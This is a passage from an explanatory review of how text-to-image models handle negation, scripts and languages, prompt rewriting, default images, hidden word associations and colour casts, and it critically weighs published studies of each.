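and chooses one answer if $s$ is positive and the other if it is negative. Training sets the weights $w$ and the number $b$, while the encoder stays unchanged. With two-number vectors, $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the vector (0.9, 0.2) gives 0.7 and counts as "requested", while (0.3, 0.8) gives −0.5 and counts as "mentioned". Because a probe can do so little by itself, high accuracy shows that the vectors already differ in a simple way.

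For every prompt, the researchers wrote a control in which the target should be drawn. For example, the control for "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" was "The coach is standing next to a tiger". The probe received only the vector for "tiger" and had to classify which sentence it came from. The target words in the test had not appeared in the probe's training. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Encoder | Negation | Mental state | Comparison | Hidden viewpoint |
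|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 95% | 81% | 87% | 53% |
| CLIP-bigG | 96% | 87% | 87% | 60% |
| T5 | 95% | 89% | 94% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 92% | 91% | 60% |

The researchers conclude that missing information in the encoder's output does not explain the failures, except for hidden viewpoints. But a token's vector carries information about the words around it, and those words differ systematically between the two sets. The originals contain words like "no", "imagines" and "like", while the controls contain words like "with", "holding" and "next to". The probe may therefore have learned to detect which kind of word is nearby, which could be enough to get most cases right, rather than whether the target is absent. Keeping the target words separate between training and test does not rule this out, because the cue words are the same in both.

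The low accuracy for hidden viewpoints would fit this simpler explanation, because in a prompt like "A desk drawer is completely closed. Inside is a green frog toy", the cue "closed" is in a different sentence from the frog. The result also doesn't show that the encoder lost the information, since the probe read only the target's vector and the backbone also receives the vector for "closed".

One could separate the explanations by training the probe on negations and testing it on comparisons. The cue words would then differ, so only something like a general sign of absence would help. One could also use sentences in which "no" leaves the target in the scene, such as "There is no doubt that a tiger is in the room".

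A second experiment partly avoids the problem. The researchers asked Qwen-Image's encoder, which can answer questions, whether the target would be visible in a picture of each original prompt. It correctly answered no for 100% of the negations, 75% of the mental states, 84% of the comparisons and 56% of the hidden viewpoints, so it can often work out the right answer. But answering a question takes further computation that isn't passed to the backbone, so the vectors the backbone receives may not contain the answer.

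The probe's certainty also did not predict which prompts would fail. Within each of the first three situations, its correlation with the failure rate was between −0.28 and 0.28, and the sign varied between encoders. If the backbone used the difference that the probe detects, prompts with a larger difference should fail less often.

### What the backbone does with the word

Huang and colleagues then measured attention inside three backbones, again comparing each prompt with its control. The percentages below show how much of the image's attention to the text went to each token of the target, on average.

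| Model | Target only mentioned | Target requested | Ratio | Cue word relative to an ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.2% | 5.0% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-Image | 4.4% | 4.8% | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The researchers calculated the ratios pair by pair, so they differ slightly from what you get by dividing the first two columns. A mentioned target got almost as much attention as a requested one, while the cue words that should have kept it out of the image got less attention than ordinary words did. For hidden viewpoints the ratio was 0.97 to 0.99, so closing the drawer made almost no difference to the attention on the frog.

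Failures were also more common where the target got more attention. In FLUX.1-dev, the failure rate rose from 44% of images in the lowest band of attention to 77% in the highest. The failure rate fell from 60% to 25% as attention to the cue words increased.

These figures suggest, but don't establish, that the backbone treats the two kinds of tiger alike. An attention weight sets only how much of a token's value a patch takes in, and the probe showed that the vector for "tiger" differs between the two sentences. The patch can therefore receive different information even when the weights are equal.

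The link between attention and failure rates is a correlation, and the high attention could be a result of the failure. Once a tiger begins to form in the image, its patches may draw more on the word "tiger". Huang and colleagues did not test this by changing the attention during generation. One could strengthen attention to the cue words or weaken attention to the target, as Ventura and colleagues did for leaking animals, and check whether the tiger disappears.

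Kaplan and colleagues' replacement test would be just as useful here. The test would replace the vector for "tiger" in the simile with the one from the sentence about standing next to a tiger. If the failure rate stayed the same, the backbone would not be using whatever the probe had detected at that word. If the rate rose, the backbone would be using that information, but not strongly enough.

Some researchers have tried to change the encoding. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) works on the text embeddings for prompts such as "A shirt with no sleeves", in models from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to FLUX.1. Elfatairy and colleagues tested a cruder change by giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a CLIP encoder trained on negation. Accuracy over their whole benchmark rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. This small gain is consistent with a backbone that can't use the better encoding, but the two runs used different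 guidance settings, and the backbone had been trained on the old encoder's vectors. The model was also poorly suited to testing negation, because it failed on nearly two-thirds of the prompts that made one positive request.

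## Scripts and languages that bring a cultural look with them

The tiger and the book in the last section were named in the prompt, but a cultural look can also come from the letters or language of a prompt that doesn't mention it. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, gave DALL·E 2 the prompt "A photo of an actress" and got images of women of various backgrounds. When they replaced the "o" in "of" with a nearly identical Korean letter, the faces, clothes and jewellery became stereotypically Korean. Lookalikes from the Arabic script and from Oriya, an Indian script, had the same kind of effect.

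Characters that look alike are called homoglyphs. Computers store each character as a number, and the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A have different numbers although they look the same on screen. The tokeniser therefore passes different tokens to the text encoder.

When the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" was replaced with a Greek A, DALL·E 2 drew Greek architecture, and two of the four cities resembled Athens. With the Scandinavian Å, it drew cities beside water. "A photo of a flag" normally produced American flags, but with a Greek A it produced Greek ones. These prompts still made sense because the changed letter was only the article "A". With a Cyrillic B in "Big Ben in the rain", the model drew rainy places without Big Ben, so a foreign letter can also stop the model from recognizing a name.

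### Measuring the shift

To measure the effect, Struppek and colleagues wrote 30 prompts with a gap where an adjective could go, such as "A small # town". Ten were about people, ten about buildings and ten about other things, such as food and clothing. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew ten images for each prompt with the gap closed and ten more, from the same seeds, with one foreign letter in the gap. A separate CLIP model compared both sets with a sentence that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town". If $x_i$ is an image made without the letter, $\tilde{x}_i$ the matching image made with it, $z_i$ the sentence and $S$ the cosine similarity, then

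$$\text{Relative Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde{x}_i, z_i) - S(x_i, z_i)}{S(x_i, z_i)}.$$

Suppose the letter raises the similarity from 0.20 to 0.26 for one prompt and from 0.25 to 0.26 for another. The relative increases are 30% and 4%, so the Relative Bias is their average, 17%.

The Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings. The Korean letter and one used in several African languages strongly affected images of people. The Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts, and the Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the effects were generally smaller, and those of the Cyrillic and African letters almost vanished, but the Korean letter's effect seemed to grow. Long prompts weakened the effect, and explicit details such as blond hair could interfere with it.

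### What the text encoder contributes

Struppek and colleagues conclude that the text encoder is the root cause. Their best evidence involves no images. They used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which here asks whether CLIP's vectors for Greek letters are closer to words like "Athens", and its vectors for Latin letters closer to words like "Washington". For each word $w$, let $s(w)$ be its average cosine similarity to a set of Latin letters minus its average similarity to a set of letters from the other script. The effect size is

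$$d = \frac{\text{mean } s(\text{Western words}) - \text{mean } s(\text{words for the other culture})}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over all the words}}.$$

A $d$ of 0 means no association, and the largest possible value is about 2. The team ran the test on the CLIP encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on a multilingual CLIP encoder trained on a hundred languages.

| Script | CLIP | Multilingual CLIP |
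|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African letters | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five results for CLIP are statistically significant, and none of those for the multilingual encoder are. So CLIP had linked Greek letters with Greece before any image generator used its vectors. But the strength of the link is a poor guide to how much the images change. Cyrillic has the largest effect size but changed the images least. This may be partly because most of the values are close to the maximum.

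The team also subtracted CLIP's vector for the Latin "o" from its vector for a Korean or Arabic lookalike, and added the difference to the encoding of an ordinary English prompt. The images took on a Korean or Arabic look although the prompt's letters had not changed.

Finally, they trained a copy of the encoder for 500 steps to give a prompt containing a homoglyph the same vector that the original encoder gives the all-Latin version. A second part of the training objective kept the vectors for ordinary prompts from changing. With the new encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the backbone unchanged, Relative Bias fell almost to zero for the five letters used in training. Image quality hardly changed. The FID score, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, rose from 17.05 to 17.22 (lower is better).

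This is a practical fix for known letters, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. The backbone receives the prompt only as vectors from the encoder, so two prompts with the same vectors will produce the same image from the same seed, wherever the link between Greek letters and Greek buildings is stored. The backbone could have learned part of that link from captions during its own training. The vector subtraction has a similar weakness, since the backbone still has to turn the added direction into a face or a building. WEAT avoids this problem because it uses only the encoder.

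### Whole prompts in another language

Many people write entire prompts in a language other than English, whereas few type a stray Greek letter by accident. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) measures whether a model follows what such a prompt describes or the language it is written in, and calls the second tendency "surface over semantics".

The prompts, such as "A photo of a German person", covered 171 cultural identities in nine wordings each, and native speakers translated them into 13 other languages. Seven models each generated one image per prompt, about 150,000 in total. A German person described in Finnish should still look German, so prompts whose language doesn't match the named culture can show which of the two affects the image more.

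Let $e$ be an image encoder's vector for the picture being scored, $\bar{e}_c$ the average for all pictures of the named culture (in any language) and $\bar{e}_l$ the average for all pictures from prompts in that language (for any culture). The score is

$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\bar{e}_c, e) - \cos(\bar{e}_l, e).$$

If the picture of the German has a similarity of 0.62 to the average "German" picture and 0.70 to the average picture from a Finnish prompt, its score is −0.08. A negative score means the language had more influence than the named culture.

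| Model | Text encoder | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | XLM-R, a multilingual language model | 0.05 |
| Kandinsky 3 | Flan-UL2, trained on text alone | −0.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | Multilingual CLIP | −0.043 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Two CLIP encoders | −0.048 |

The means for Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev lie between those of Kandinsky 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. The order of the models is probably more informative than the sign of their scores. One average covers 171 cultures and the other 14 languages, so a picture influenced equally by culture and language may not score exactly zero. Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion has a strong tendency to follow the language for at least two languages. But they define "strong" as the lowest quarter of all model–language pairs, so some pairs had to qualify.

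To check the score, three people with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds looked at 450 of the images. For each image, they chose from five cultures: the named culture, one that matched the prompt's language and three picked at random. The score agreed with the majority choice 74.0% of the time, compared with 78.2% for a method based on CLIPScore. Without the English prompts, the new score agreed more often than the CLIPScore method, at 79.1% against 76.3%. For English alone, the new score was right only 51% of the time. When it classed an image as following the language, it was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 86.8% for CLIPScore.

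So the score isn't clearly more accurate overall. But because it compares images only with other images, it doesn't depend on how well CLIP handles Amharic, and it can be applied to images too poor to match any caption. The researchers needed this for a layer-by-layer test with Diffusion Lens, which generates images from a text encoder's intermediate layers. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3, the scores were only slightly negative in early layers, except for Amharic in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and became more negative in later ones. In Kandinsky 3, the scores for European languages moved back towards zero from layer 20, while those for most Asian languages kept falling.

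Holtermann and colleagues take this as a sign that an encoder trained on little text in a language relies on the language's surface features, and that later layers amplify the tendency. The result could also come from the way they measured it. They compared each picture with averages for the same layer, and pictures from early layers are often close to visual noise. A noisy picture would resemble the culture's average and the language's average about equally, so early scores should be near zero even if the encoder had already identified the language.

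### Letters as unstated adjectives

These looks most likely come from the web data used for training. People who write captions in Greek are mostly in Greece or writing about it, so their captions often come with pictures of Greek towns, food and flags. A model that learns to match pictures to captions does better if it treats a Greek letter much like the adjective "Greek". Struppek and colleagues suggest this explanation when they describe homoglyphs as adjectives that add implicit cultural features.

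If this is right, a script or language tied to one place should bring a clearer cultural look than one used worldwide. Struppek and colleagues did find clearer effects for scripts used in few places, such as Greek. The letter "ọ", which Vietnamese and several African languages use, made DALL·E 2's images look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African.

Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, found a similar pattern with six text-to-image models, ten languages and 200 concepts such as "king" and "wedding". They used an image-reading model to identify each picture's country of origin. Its accuracy, averaged across the six generators, was highest for Russian (0.73) and Hindi (0.69) and below 0.3 for English and Spanish. They suggest that English is too common in the training data to carry a particular culture, while the scarcer data in other languages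 is more culturally specific. These averages include prompts that name the nationality in English, so they don't isolate the effect of the language.

Ventura and colleagues also added meaningless strings of letters to English prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Chinese and Hindi strings produced the expected culture for all six concepts tested, and Arabic strings for five, matching the results of naming the nationality outright. Because the strings have no dictionary meaning, this supports the idea that the script itself carries a look. But the team chose the letters with a search that maximised their similarity to a sentence naming the culture, and then scored the images with a similar measure. Random strings may have a much weaker effect.

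All this evidence is indirect, because neither Struppek and colleagues nor Holtermann and colleagues counted how often captions in a given script accompany pictures of the matching region, or retrained a generator without those captions.

### When the model can't read the sentence

A prompt in another language may also fail because the model doesn't interpret it correctly. *PaMuk-Bench* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, 2026) translated 10,200 English prompts into six languages. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's CLIPScore fell from 27.1 in English to an average of 16.8 in the other languages, and PixArt-Sigma's fell from 26.3 to 15.6. Both models did worst in Arabic and Hindi. Further training on translated prompts raised the averages to 22.4 and 23.8, so much of the loss came from too little training in those languages.

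Poor understanding alone wouldn't explain the homoglyph results, where the rest of the prompt was in English and the images still showed an actress. It probably explains some of the results for prompts written entirely in another language. Holtermann and colleagues had to warn their annotators that some pictures would show landscapes or animals where the prompt had asked for a person. With Finnish prompts the models often drew snowy forests, and one Stable Diffusion model put trees in over 68% of its images. Finnish uses the Latin alphabet, so the words alone must have prompted the forests. A model that can't interpret a Finnish sentence may still detect that it is Finnish and draw what usually accompanies Finnish text. In that case, both poor understanding and co-occurrence would contribute to the result.

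Descriptions of Kandinsky 3's images for Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic prompts often contained words such as "butterflies", "fantastical" and "dreamlike". These languages belong to five families, so the look they shared probably didn't come from the culture of any of them. Kandinsky 3's encoder, Flan-UL2, may be unable to tell their characters apart. Ventura and colleagues checked DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, and found no characters for five of their ten languages (Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi). Flan-UL2 belongs to the same family of Google models as T5 and probably has a similar gap.

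The same gap could help locate the effect in FLUX.1-dev, which gets token vectors from T5 and one vector for the whole prompt from CLIP. This model's images strongly followed the prompt's language when it was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. If T5 can't represent most Chinese characters, a Chinese look probably reaches the backbone through the CLIP vector. One could test this by keeping the Chinese prompt for T5 and giving CLIP the English translation.

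Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite failure in *Where Culture Fades*. They think a prompt in Turkish or Japanese should produce a building or jug that looks local, and they found that it often doesn't. They gave several models plain descriptions of objects and people in 15 languages. Two image-reading models then labelled each picture with one of 15 cultures or marked its culture as unrecognisable. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

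| Model | Culture recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 9.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 14.8% |
| AltDiffusion | 23.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 25.1% |

Stable Diffusion XL ranks last here, although it followed the prompt's language most in Holtermann and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but it suggests that a language can strongly change a picture without giving it the look of its speakers' culture. A negative surface-over-semantics score should therefore not be read as a measure of stereotyping.

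### Do multilingual encoders escape?

AltDiffusion provides the strongest evidence for using a multilingual encoder, since it was the only model with a positive mean score. It still tended to follow the language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, three of the four languages in the study that it doesn't officially support. "Saree" appeared in descriptions of more than 16% of its images from Hindi prompts. This pattern is good evidence that training on a language helps, but AltDiffusion's backbone also differs from the others, so the encoder may not be the only cause.

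The Kandinsky 2.1 result is a reason not to rely on the encoder alone. The model uses the same type of multilingual CLIP encoder that showed no significant association in WEAT, yet its mean score was almost as low as that of Stable Diffusion XL. WEAT covered only single letters, and whole sentences may carry stronger associations. The backbone could also have learned to link a language's vectors with a cultural look, even if the encoder did not.

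A multilingual encoder can also replace one unrequested look with another. Ventura and colleagues found fewer signs of the prompt's language in AltDiffusion's images than in Stable Diffusion 2.1's, and suggested that training had moved the vectors for different languages closer together. Whenever AltDiffusion's images from translated words were matched to the wrong culture, that culture was American or German. Some users may find a Western default harder to notice than a look tied to the prompt's language.

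Evidence on language-model encoders is limited. Ventura and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Llama 2 in place of CLIP, and its images still contained recognisable cultural cues. But Llama 2's training text was mostly English, and the published averages again include prompts that name the nationality. None of the seven models in the surface-over-semantics study uses a recent multilingual language model such as Qwen3, so the study's results may not apply to generators that do.

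Editing a multilingual text encoder can change the cultural look of a model's images. Shi and colleagues identified a small set of culture-related features in one layer of AltDiffusion's text encoder. For prompts that named a culture, switching these features off lowered the share of images with a recognisable culture from 44.5% to 12.0%, while switching off the same number of random features lowered it only to 42.5%. This drop may only show that the edit erased the effect of a word like "Chinese". Strengthening the features gave better evidence, because it raised recognition from 23.1% to 30.1% for prompts with no such word. The model could evidently draw cultural looks that the plain prompts had not produced.

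### Looks that the rewriter adds

Some commercial products rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, gave DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 everyday prompts in 15 languages. DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4 rewrote every prompt in English, so a foreign script may never reach their image generators. GPT-Image-1.5 left about half of its rewritten prompts in other languages.

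The prompts named places, as in "a living room in Italy", and the rewriters added details associated with those places. For Finland, they kept inserting words like "snow", "pine" and "birch", even when the subject was advertising or politics. To test whether this affected the images, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten English prompts to two open models that have no rewriter. Among FLUX.2-dev's images for British prompts, the share whose descriptions mentioned "union", as in Union Jack, rose from 12% with the original prompts to 40% with the rewritten ones.

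They also used prompts about Switzerland to separate the effect of language from the effect of rewriting. Images from untranslated English prompts and from German, French and Italian translations differed mostly in things with no cultural connection, such as billboards and stovetops. Rewriting the English prompt added lederhosen and fondue. The team did not remove images where the model had misinterpreted the translation, which may account for some of the billboards. Every prompt named Switzerland, so the test can't show whether a rewriter would add fondue just because someone wrote in Swiss German.

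## Default motifs, artists' styles and colour casts

When a rewriter adds fondue, anyone who can read the rewritten prompt can find the cause. The cause is harder to find when a user names a style and gets a different one. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Liu and Chilton, 2021) tested 12 subjects, such as a man or a river, in each of 51 styles. One was mola, a Latin American folk art with bright colours and heavily stylised figures. "Mola" is also the name of a fish, and the mola pictures all came out mostly blue, with many of the subjects looking partly like fish.

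The system was VQGAN+CLIP, which starts from noise and adjusts the image over hundreds of steps to bring its CLIP vector closer to the prompt's. VQGAN, which draws the image, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that includes many animals. Liu and Chilton suspect that these animals explain the fish. But VQGAN receives no text, so the link between the word "mola" and fish must have come from CLIP, and ImageNet could only have made fish easier to draw.

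Other style words failed in similar ways. "Dark academia", a Gothic look popular on social media, often produced a green-haired cartoon character, possibly because of the anime *My Hero Academia*. A prompt for a man in the style of action painting, which uses drips and splatters, produced a man in action. "Unreal engine", the name of software for making games, added textured rocks and grass to most scenes. Two annotators rated non-Western styles 2.95 out of 5 on average and Western ones 2.92, so the mola result doesn't reflect a general weakness with non-Western art.

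### What Midjourney draws for unfamiliar words

In these cases CLIP had linked the style word to the wrong thing. A word the model has barely learned can have a different effect. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied "default images", which closely resemble each other although their prompts are unrelated. They wrote 130 short prompts for version 6.1 of Midjourney, a closed commercial generator.

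| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Rare or invented names | Kirk Kirkson |
| Altered words | tractoajrte |
| Web addresses | www.quora.com |
| Finnish and Tagalog words | hevonen (horse) |
| Glitch tokens, which make language models behave oddly | rawdownload |
| Syllables and abbreviations | BCD |

The team looked for prompts that were rare or missing in a search tool covering 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. Midjourney's training data is secret, so this was only a rough check.

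Each prompt produced four images, and every prompt used the same seed setting. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 images by eye and found ten default images that kept recurring. One, which they named Lady-Birdhead, is a portrait of a woman with a bird where her hat would be. A single prompt could produce several default images, and the Tagalog words for child, dog and fire produced overlapping sets.

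The team then varied the conditions in small follow-up tests:

- With a different seed, the same prompt gave a different default image. The two shared some motifs, but a viewer might not connect them.
- Adding "in the style of cubism" or "oil on canvas" to "kinkku", Finnish for ham, changed the look but kept the motif.
- In longer prompts, familiar words took over and the default images disappeared.
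- Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar images for the same prompt. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract ones, again with motifs such as portraits merged with plants or animals.

The seed may have this effect because an unfamiliar word gives guidance little to exaggerate. If the word only moves a number in the estimate from 0.20 (with an empty prompt) to 0.21, a guidance scale of 4.5 gives 0.245, which is still close to the empty-prompt value. Different unfamiliar words would then produce similar pictures from the same seed, and changing the seed would change the pictures.

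We don't know whether Midjourney works this way, and Simonen and colleagues warn that its sampling method or hidden prompt rewriting may contribute. One could test the explanation on an open model by comparing the pictures for unfamiliar words with the picture for an empty prompt, all generated from the same seed.

To find out whether ordinary users get default images, the researchers collected 189,432 prompts of up to 25 characters and the 757,728 resulting images from Midjourney's public chat channels. They grouped images with very similar CLIP vectors, then discarded groups whose prompts mostly shared a word or were close in meaning. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, about 4.8% of all the images collected. Common motifs included floating islands, endless staircases and what looked like the same person. None of the ten default images from the first experiment appeared, which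 fits the explanation above because most users' seeds are random.

The team left out longer prompts, so the 4.8% isn't a rate for Midjourney as a whole, and it may be too high even for short prompts. The team didn't estimate how many groups would form by chance. It also used a model trained mainly on English to compare the prompts' meanings, although fewer than half the prompts were in English, so an Italian and a Romanian prompt for the same thing could have counted as unrelated.

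### Invented words in DALL·E 2

Some nonsense words seem to produce a specific subject instead of a general default. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked DALL·E 2 for an image of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. The model spelled badly, so the subtitles were gibberish. When the researchers used that gibberish as prompts, "Vicootes" gave vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds. A longer phrase gave insects or other pests in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. Joining the bird and insect phrases with "eating" sometimes produced birds eating insects.

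Daras and Dimakis called this a hidden vocabulary. They suspected that CLIP's vector for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" happened to lie close to its vector for "bird". They also acknowledged that some of the gibberish produced random images and that reliable phrases took a lot of searching to find.

Other researchers soon disputed the claim. According to Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, Benjamin Hilton added "3D render" to the insect phrase and got sea creatures and rocks. Hilton's best guess was chance, or possibly that the bird phrase looks like a Latin species name. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* notes that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a bird family, and may share tokens with such names. In a 2022 Twitter thread, the AI researcher Joscha Bach accepted that the bird phrase worked but called its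 connection to the drawn subtitles spurious, because DALL·E 2 produced different gibberish every time.

The claim that the bird phrase produces birds is fairly well supported. Vice and Bach both accept it, although Daras and Dimakis sometimes got flying insects when they asked for particular styles. The claim that the gibberish in a picture carries the prompt's meaning has much less support, because Daras and Dimakis selected the phrases that worked and gave almost no counts. A fair test would use every string from pictures of several subjects as a prompt, and check whether strings from the vegetable pictures produce vegetables more often than the other strings. It would also need random nonsense as a control. If DALL·E 2 often drew animals for any nonsense, the insect phrase would be much less surprising.

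### Breaking a concept down into other words

Ordinary words can also bring in styles that a user didn't request. To find out which, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, developed Conceptor, a method that searches for a mixture of words that reproduces a concept's images. For "painter", it works on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as follows:

1. Generate 100 images of a painter.
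2. From the text encoder's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, keep the 5,000 that CLIP rates as most similar to the average of those images.
3. Use a small network to give each token a weight of zero or more, multiply each token's vector by its weight, and add up the results.
4. Add noise to the 100 images and have the backbone estimate that noise, with the sum standing in for "painter" in the prompt. Train the small network to improve the estimate, leaving the image generator unchanged.
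5. Keep the 50 tokens with the largest weights.

The result is an artificial token

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of a real token and $\alpha_i$ its weight. During training, an extra term in the objective keeps this short sum pointing in nearly the same direction as the full one. A person can then read the tokens with the largest weights as a description of the concept.

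To explain a single picture, Conceptor leaves one token out of the sum and generates again from the same seed. If CLIP rates the new picture as almost identical to the original, that token stays out. Conceptor repeats this until removing any remaining token would noticeably change the picture.

Of 100 pictures of a painter, 67 had at least one famous artist's name among their remaining tokens, although the prompt named nobody. In the examples the researchers show, removing those names either completely changed the painting in the picture or removed it. Famous people also dominated some other concepts. "Composer" broke down into names such as Schubert and Beethoven, and "president" into American presidents. When the researchers removed "Trump" from the mixture for one picture of a president, the man in it looked like Obama.

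Other associations were based on appearance. A picture of a snake broke down into "twisted" and "gecko", and a camel got its colour and texture from "cashmere". The tokens for "journalist" included "refugee" and "jews", associations that might not be visible in the pictures.

To test whether the mixtures reproduce the original images, the team generated 100 images with the original words and 100 with the mixture for each of 188 concepts, using seeds not used in training. Across all concepts, the FID score between the two sets was 9.8, where lower means more similar. The best alternative method scored 18.2, and two sets made from the original words scored 7.1. The mixtures were also fairly stable. When the team repeated the process with new images and a new starting point, about eight of the top ten tokens stayed the same for concrete concepts and about seven for abstract ones.

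The mixture is a good substitute for the word, but it may not show how the model represents the word. There are far more tokens than numbers in each vector, so many different mixtures can add up to the same result. The mixture also differs from the original word, since the model removed noise from new images of the concept better with the mixture than with the word. Removing "Monet" therefore shows that the mixture relies on Monet, which is good but indirect evidence that "painter" does too. A more direct test would edit the model so that it could no longer imitate Monet, then give it the original prompt.

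Conceptor also doesn't locate the association within the model. The mixture enters before the text encoder, so either the encoder or the backbone could be responsible. Finding the components that produce a style requires other methods.

Each item in the mixture has to be a single token, so "palm tree" can't be an item and a full name can appear only in pieces. A token's effect also depends on the others in the mixture. On its own, "link" produces the video-game character Link, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid span across the picture. Someone who reads each word separately could easily misunderstand what it contributes.

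### The yellow tint in GPT-4o's images

Monet's influence comes with the word "painter" and would probably disappear if the prompt named a different occupation. Current models still have defaults tied to particular words. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) supports several hypotheses about which coat colour Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image favours when a prompt for a cat doesn't specify one. A look that appears regardless of the subject probably needs a different explanation.

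The best-known example is the yellowish tint that users noticed in many pictures from GPT-4o's image generator soon after OpenAI announced it on 25 March 2025 (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). *GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) listed occasional colour bias among the model's weaknesses.

Freepik's *Fixing OpenAI's color bias with simple RGB scaling* describes how the company tried to measure the tint by asking GPT-4o for exact copies of a set of images and comparing the average red, green and blue values before and after. The copies were slightly darker in all three colours, but blue fell the most. In an invented example, a light grey patch has the value 200 for each colour, and its copy has 192 for red, 190 for green and 170 for blue. Red and green light together look yellow, so the patch turns yellowish. Freepik's correction multiplies each colour by its own factor, which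 here would be 200/170, or about 1.18, for blue.

The original colours were known, so a sunset or a candle in the scene can't explain the shift. Freepik says every copy had the tint, but it doesn't say how many images it tested, and it sells image tools that include a colour correction. Copying an image also differs from generating one from text. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o often changed the colour tone when editing images, so part of the shift could be specific to editing.

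TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images* calls the tint specific to ChatGPT and mentions theories that the model was imitating old paintings or had trained on many warm-toned images. It gives no explanation from OpenAI, which doesn't appear to have published one.

Image generators other than ChatGPT also produce unusual colours. *CoDA* (2026) compared real photographs with generated images that matched them in content and composition, and found clear differences in colour. The subject of the pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, but this doesn't show that other generators share ChatGPT's yellow tint.

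It is unclear whether OpenAI's later models still have the yellow tint. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) adjusted for warm lighting and colour grading before measuring skin tones in images from GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana, but this was a precaution against misleading skin measurements and did not measure a tint. In April 2026, a user on a Microsoft forum was still asking whether GPT Image 2 had lost the "yellow filter" (Azael123 (2026), in *I showed my son the GPT Image 2 leaks*). Repeating Freepik's copying test on the newer models would be an easy way to find out.

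### How preference tuning could create a default look

A reply on the same forum blamed the way OpenAI tunes its models for safety and preference. In preference tuning, people choose the image they prefer from each pair, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the generator to get higher scores. They usually add a penalty if the generator moves too far from the original model.

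A small preference could have a large effect. Suppose the warmth $w$ of a model's pictures follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the score rises by $a$ for each unit of warmth. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(w) \propto p(w)\,e^{aw/\beta},$$

which is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of $\mu + a\sigma^2/\beta$.

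With invented values of $\sigma = 10$ and $a = 0.02$, a picture 10 units warmer than another scores 0.2 higher. In the usual model of such choices, people would prefer the warmer picture with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 55%. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the average warmth rises by 0.02 × 100 / 0.1 = 20 units, or two standard deviations. A slight preference for warm pictures could therefore produce a model whose pictures nearly all look warm.

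The shift doesn't depend on $\mu$, so pictures of snow and deserts would become warmer by the same amount if they had the same spread and people's preference for warmth was the same for both. If people liked warm light only in portraits, the tint would depend on whether the prompt was for a portrait.

This calculation shows that preference tuning could cause a tint like GPT-4o's, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Too many warm images in the training data, or a fault in the part of the system that produces the final pixels, could have a similar effect. Comparing images generated from the same prompts and seeds before and after tuning would separate preference tuning from the other two explanations. Only OpenAI can do this for GPT-4o, but outside researchers could try it on an open model whose developers have released both versions.

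## Heat maps that link words to parts of the image

If a tiger appears on the coach's banner, it would help to know which parts of the picture the word "tiger" influenced. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to estimate this for Stable Diffusion using attention weights, numbers that the model already calculates when it generates a picture. Calculating how every pixel depends on every word would have taken too much computation, and even small changes to a prompt altered the picture so much that comparing before and after was little use.

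### How DAAM makes a map

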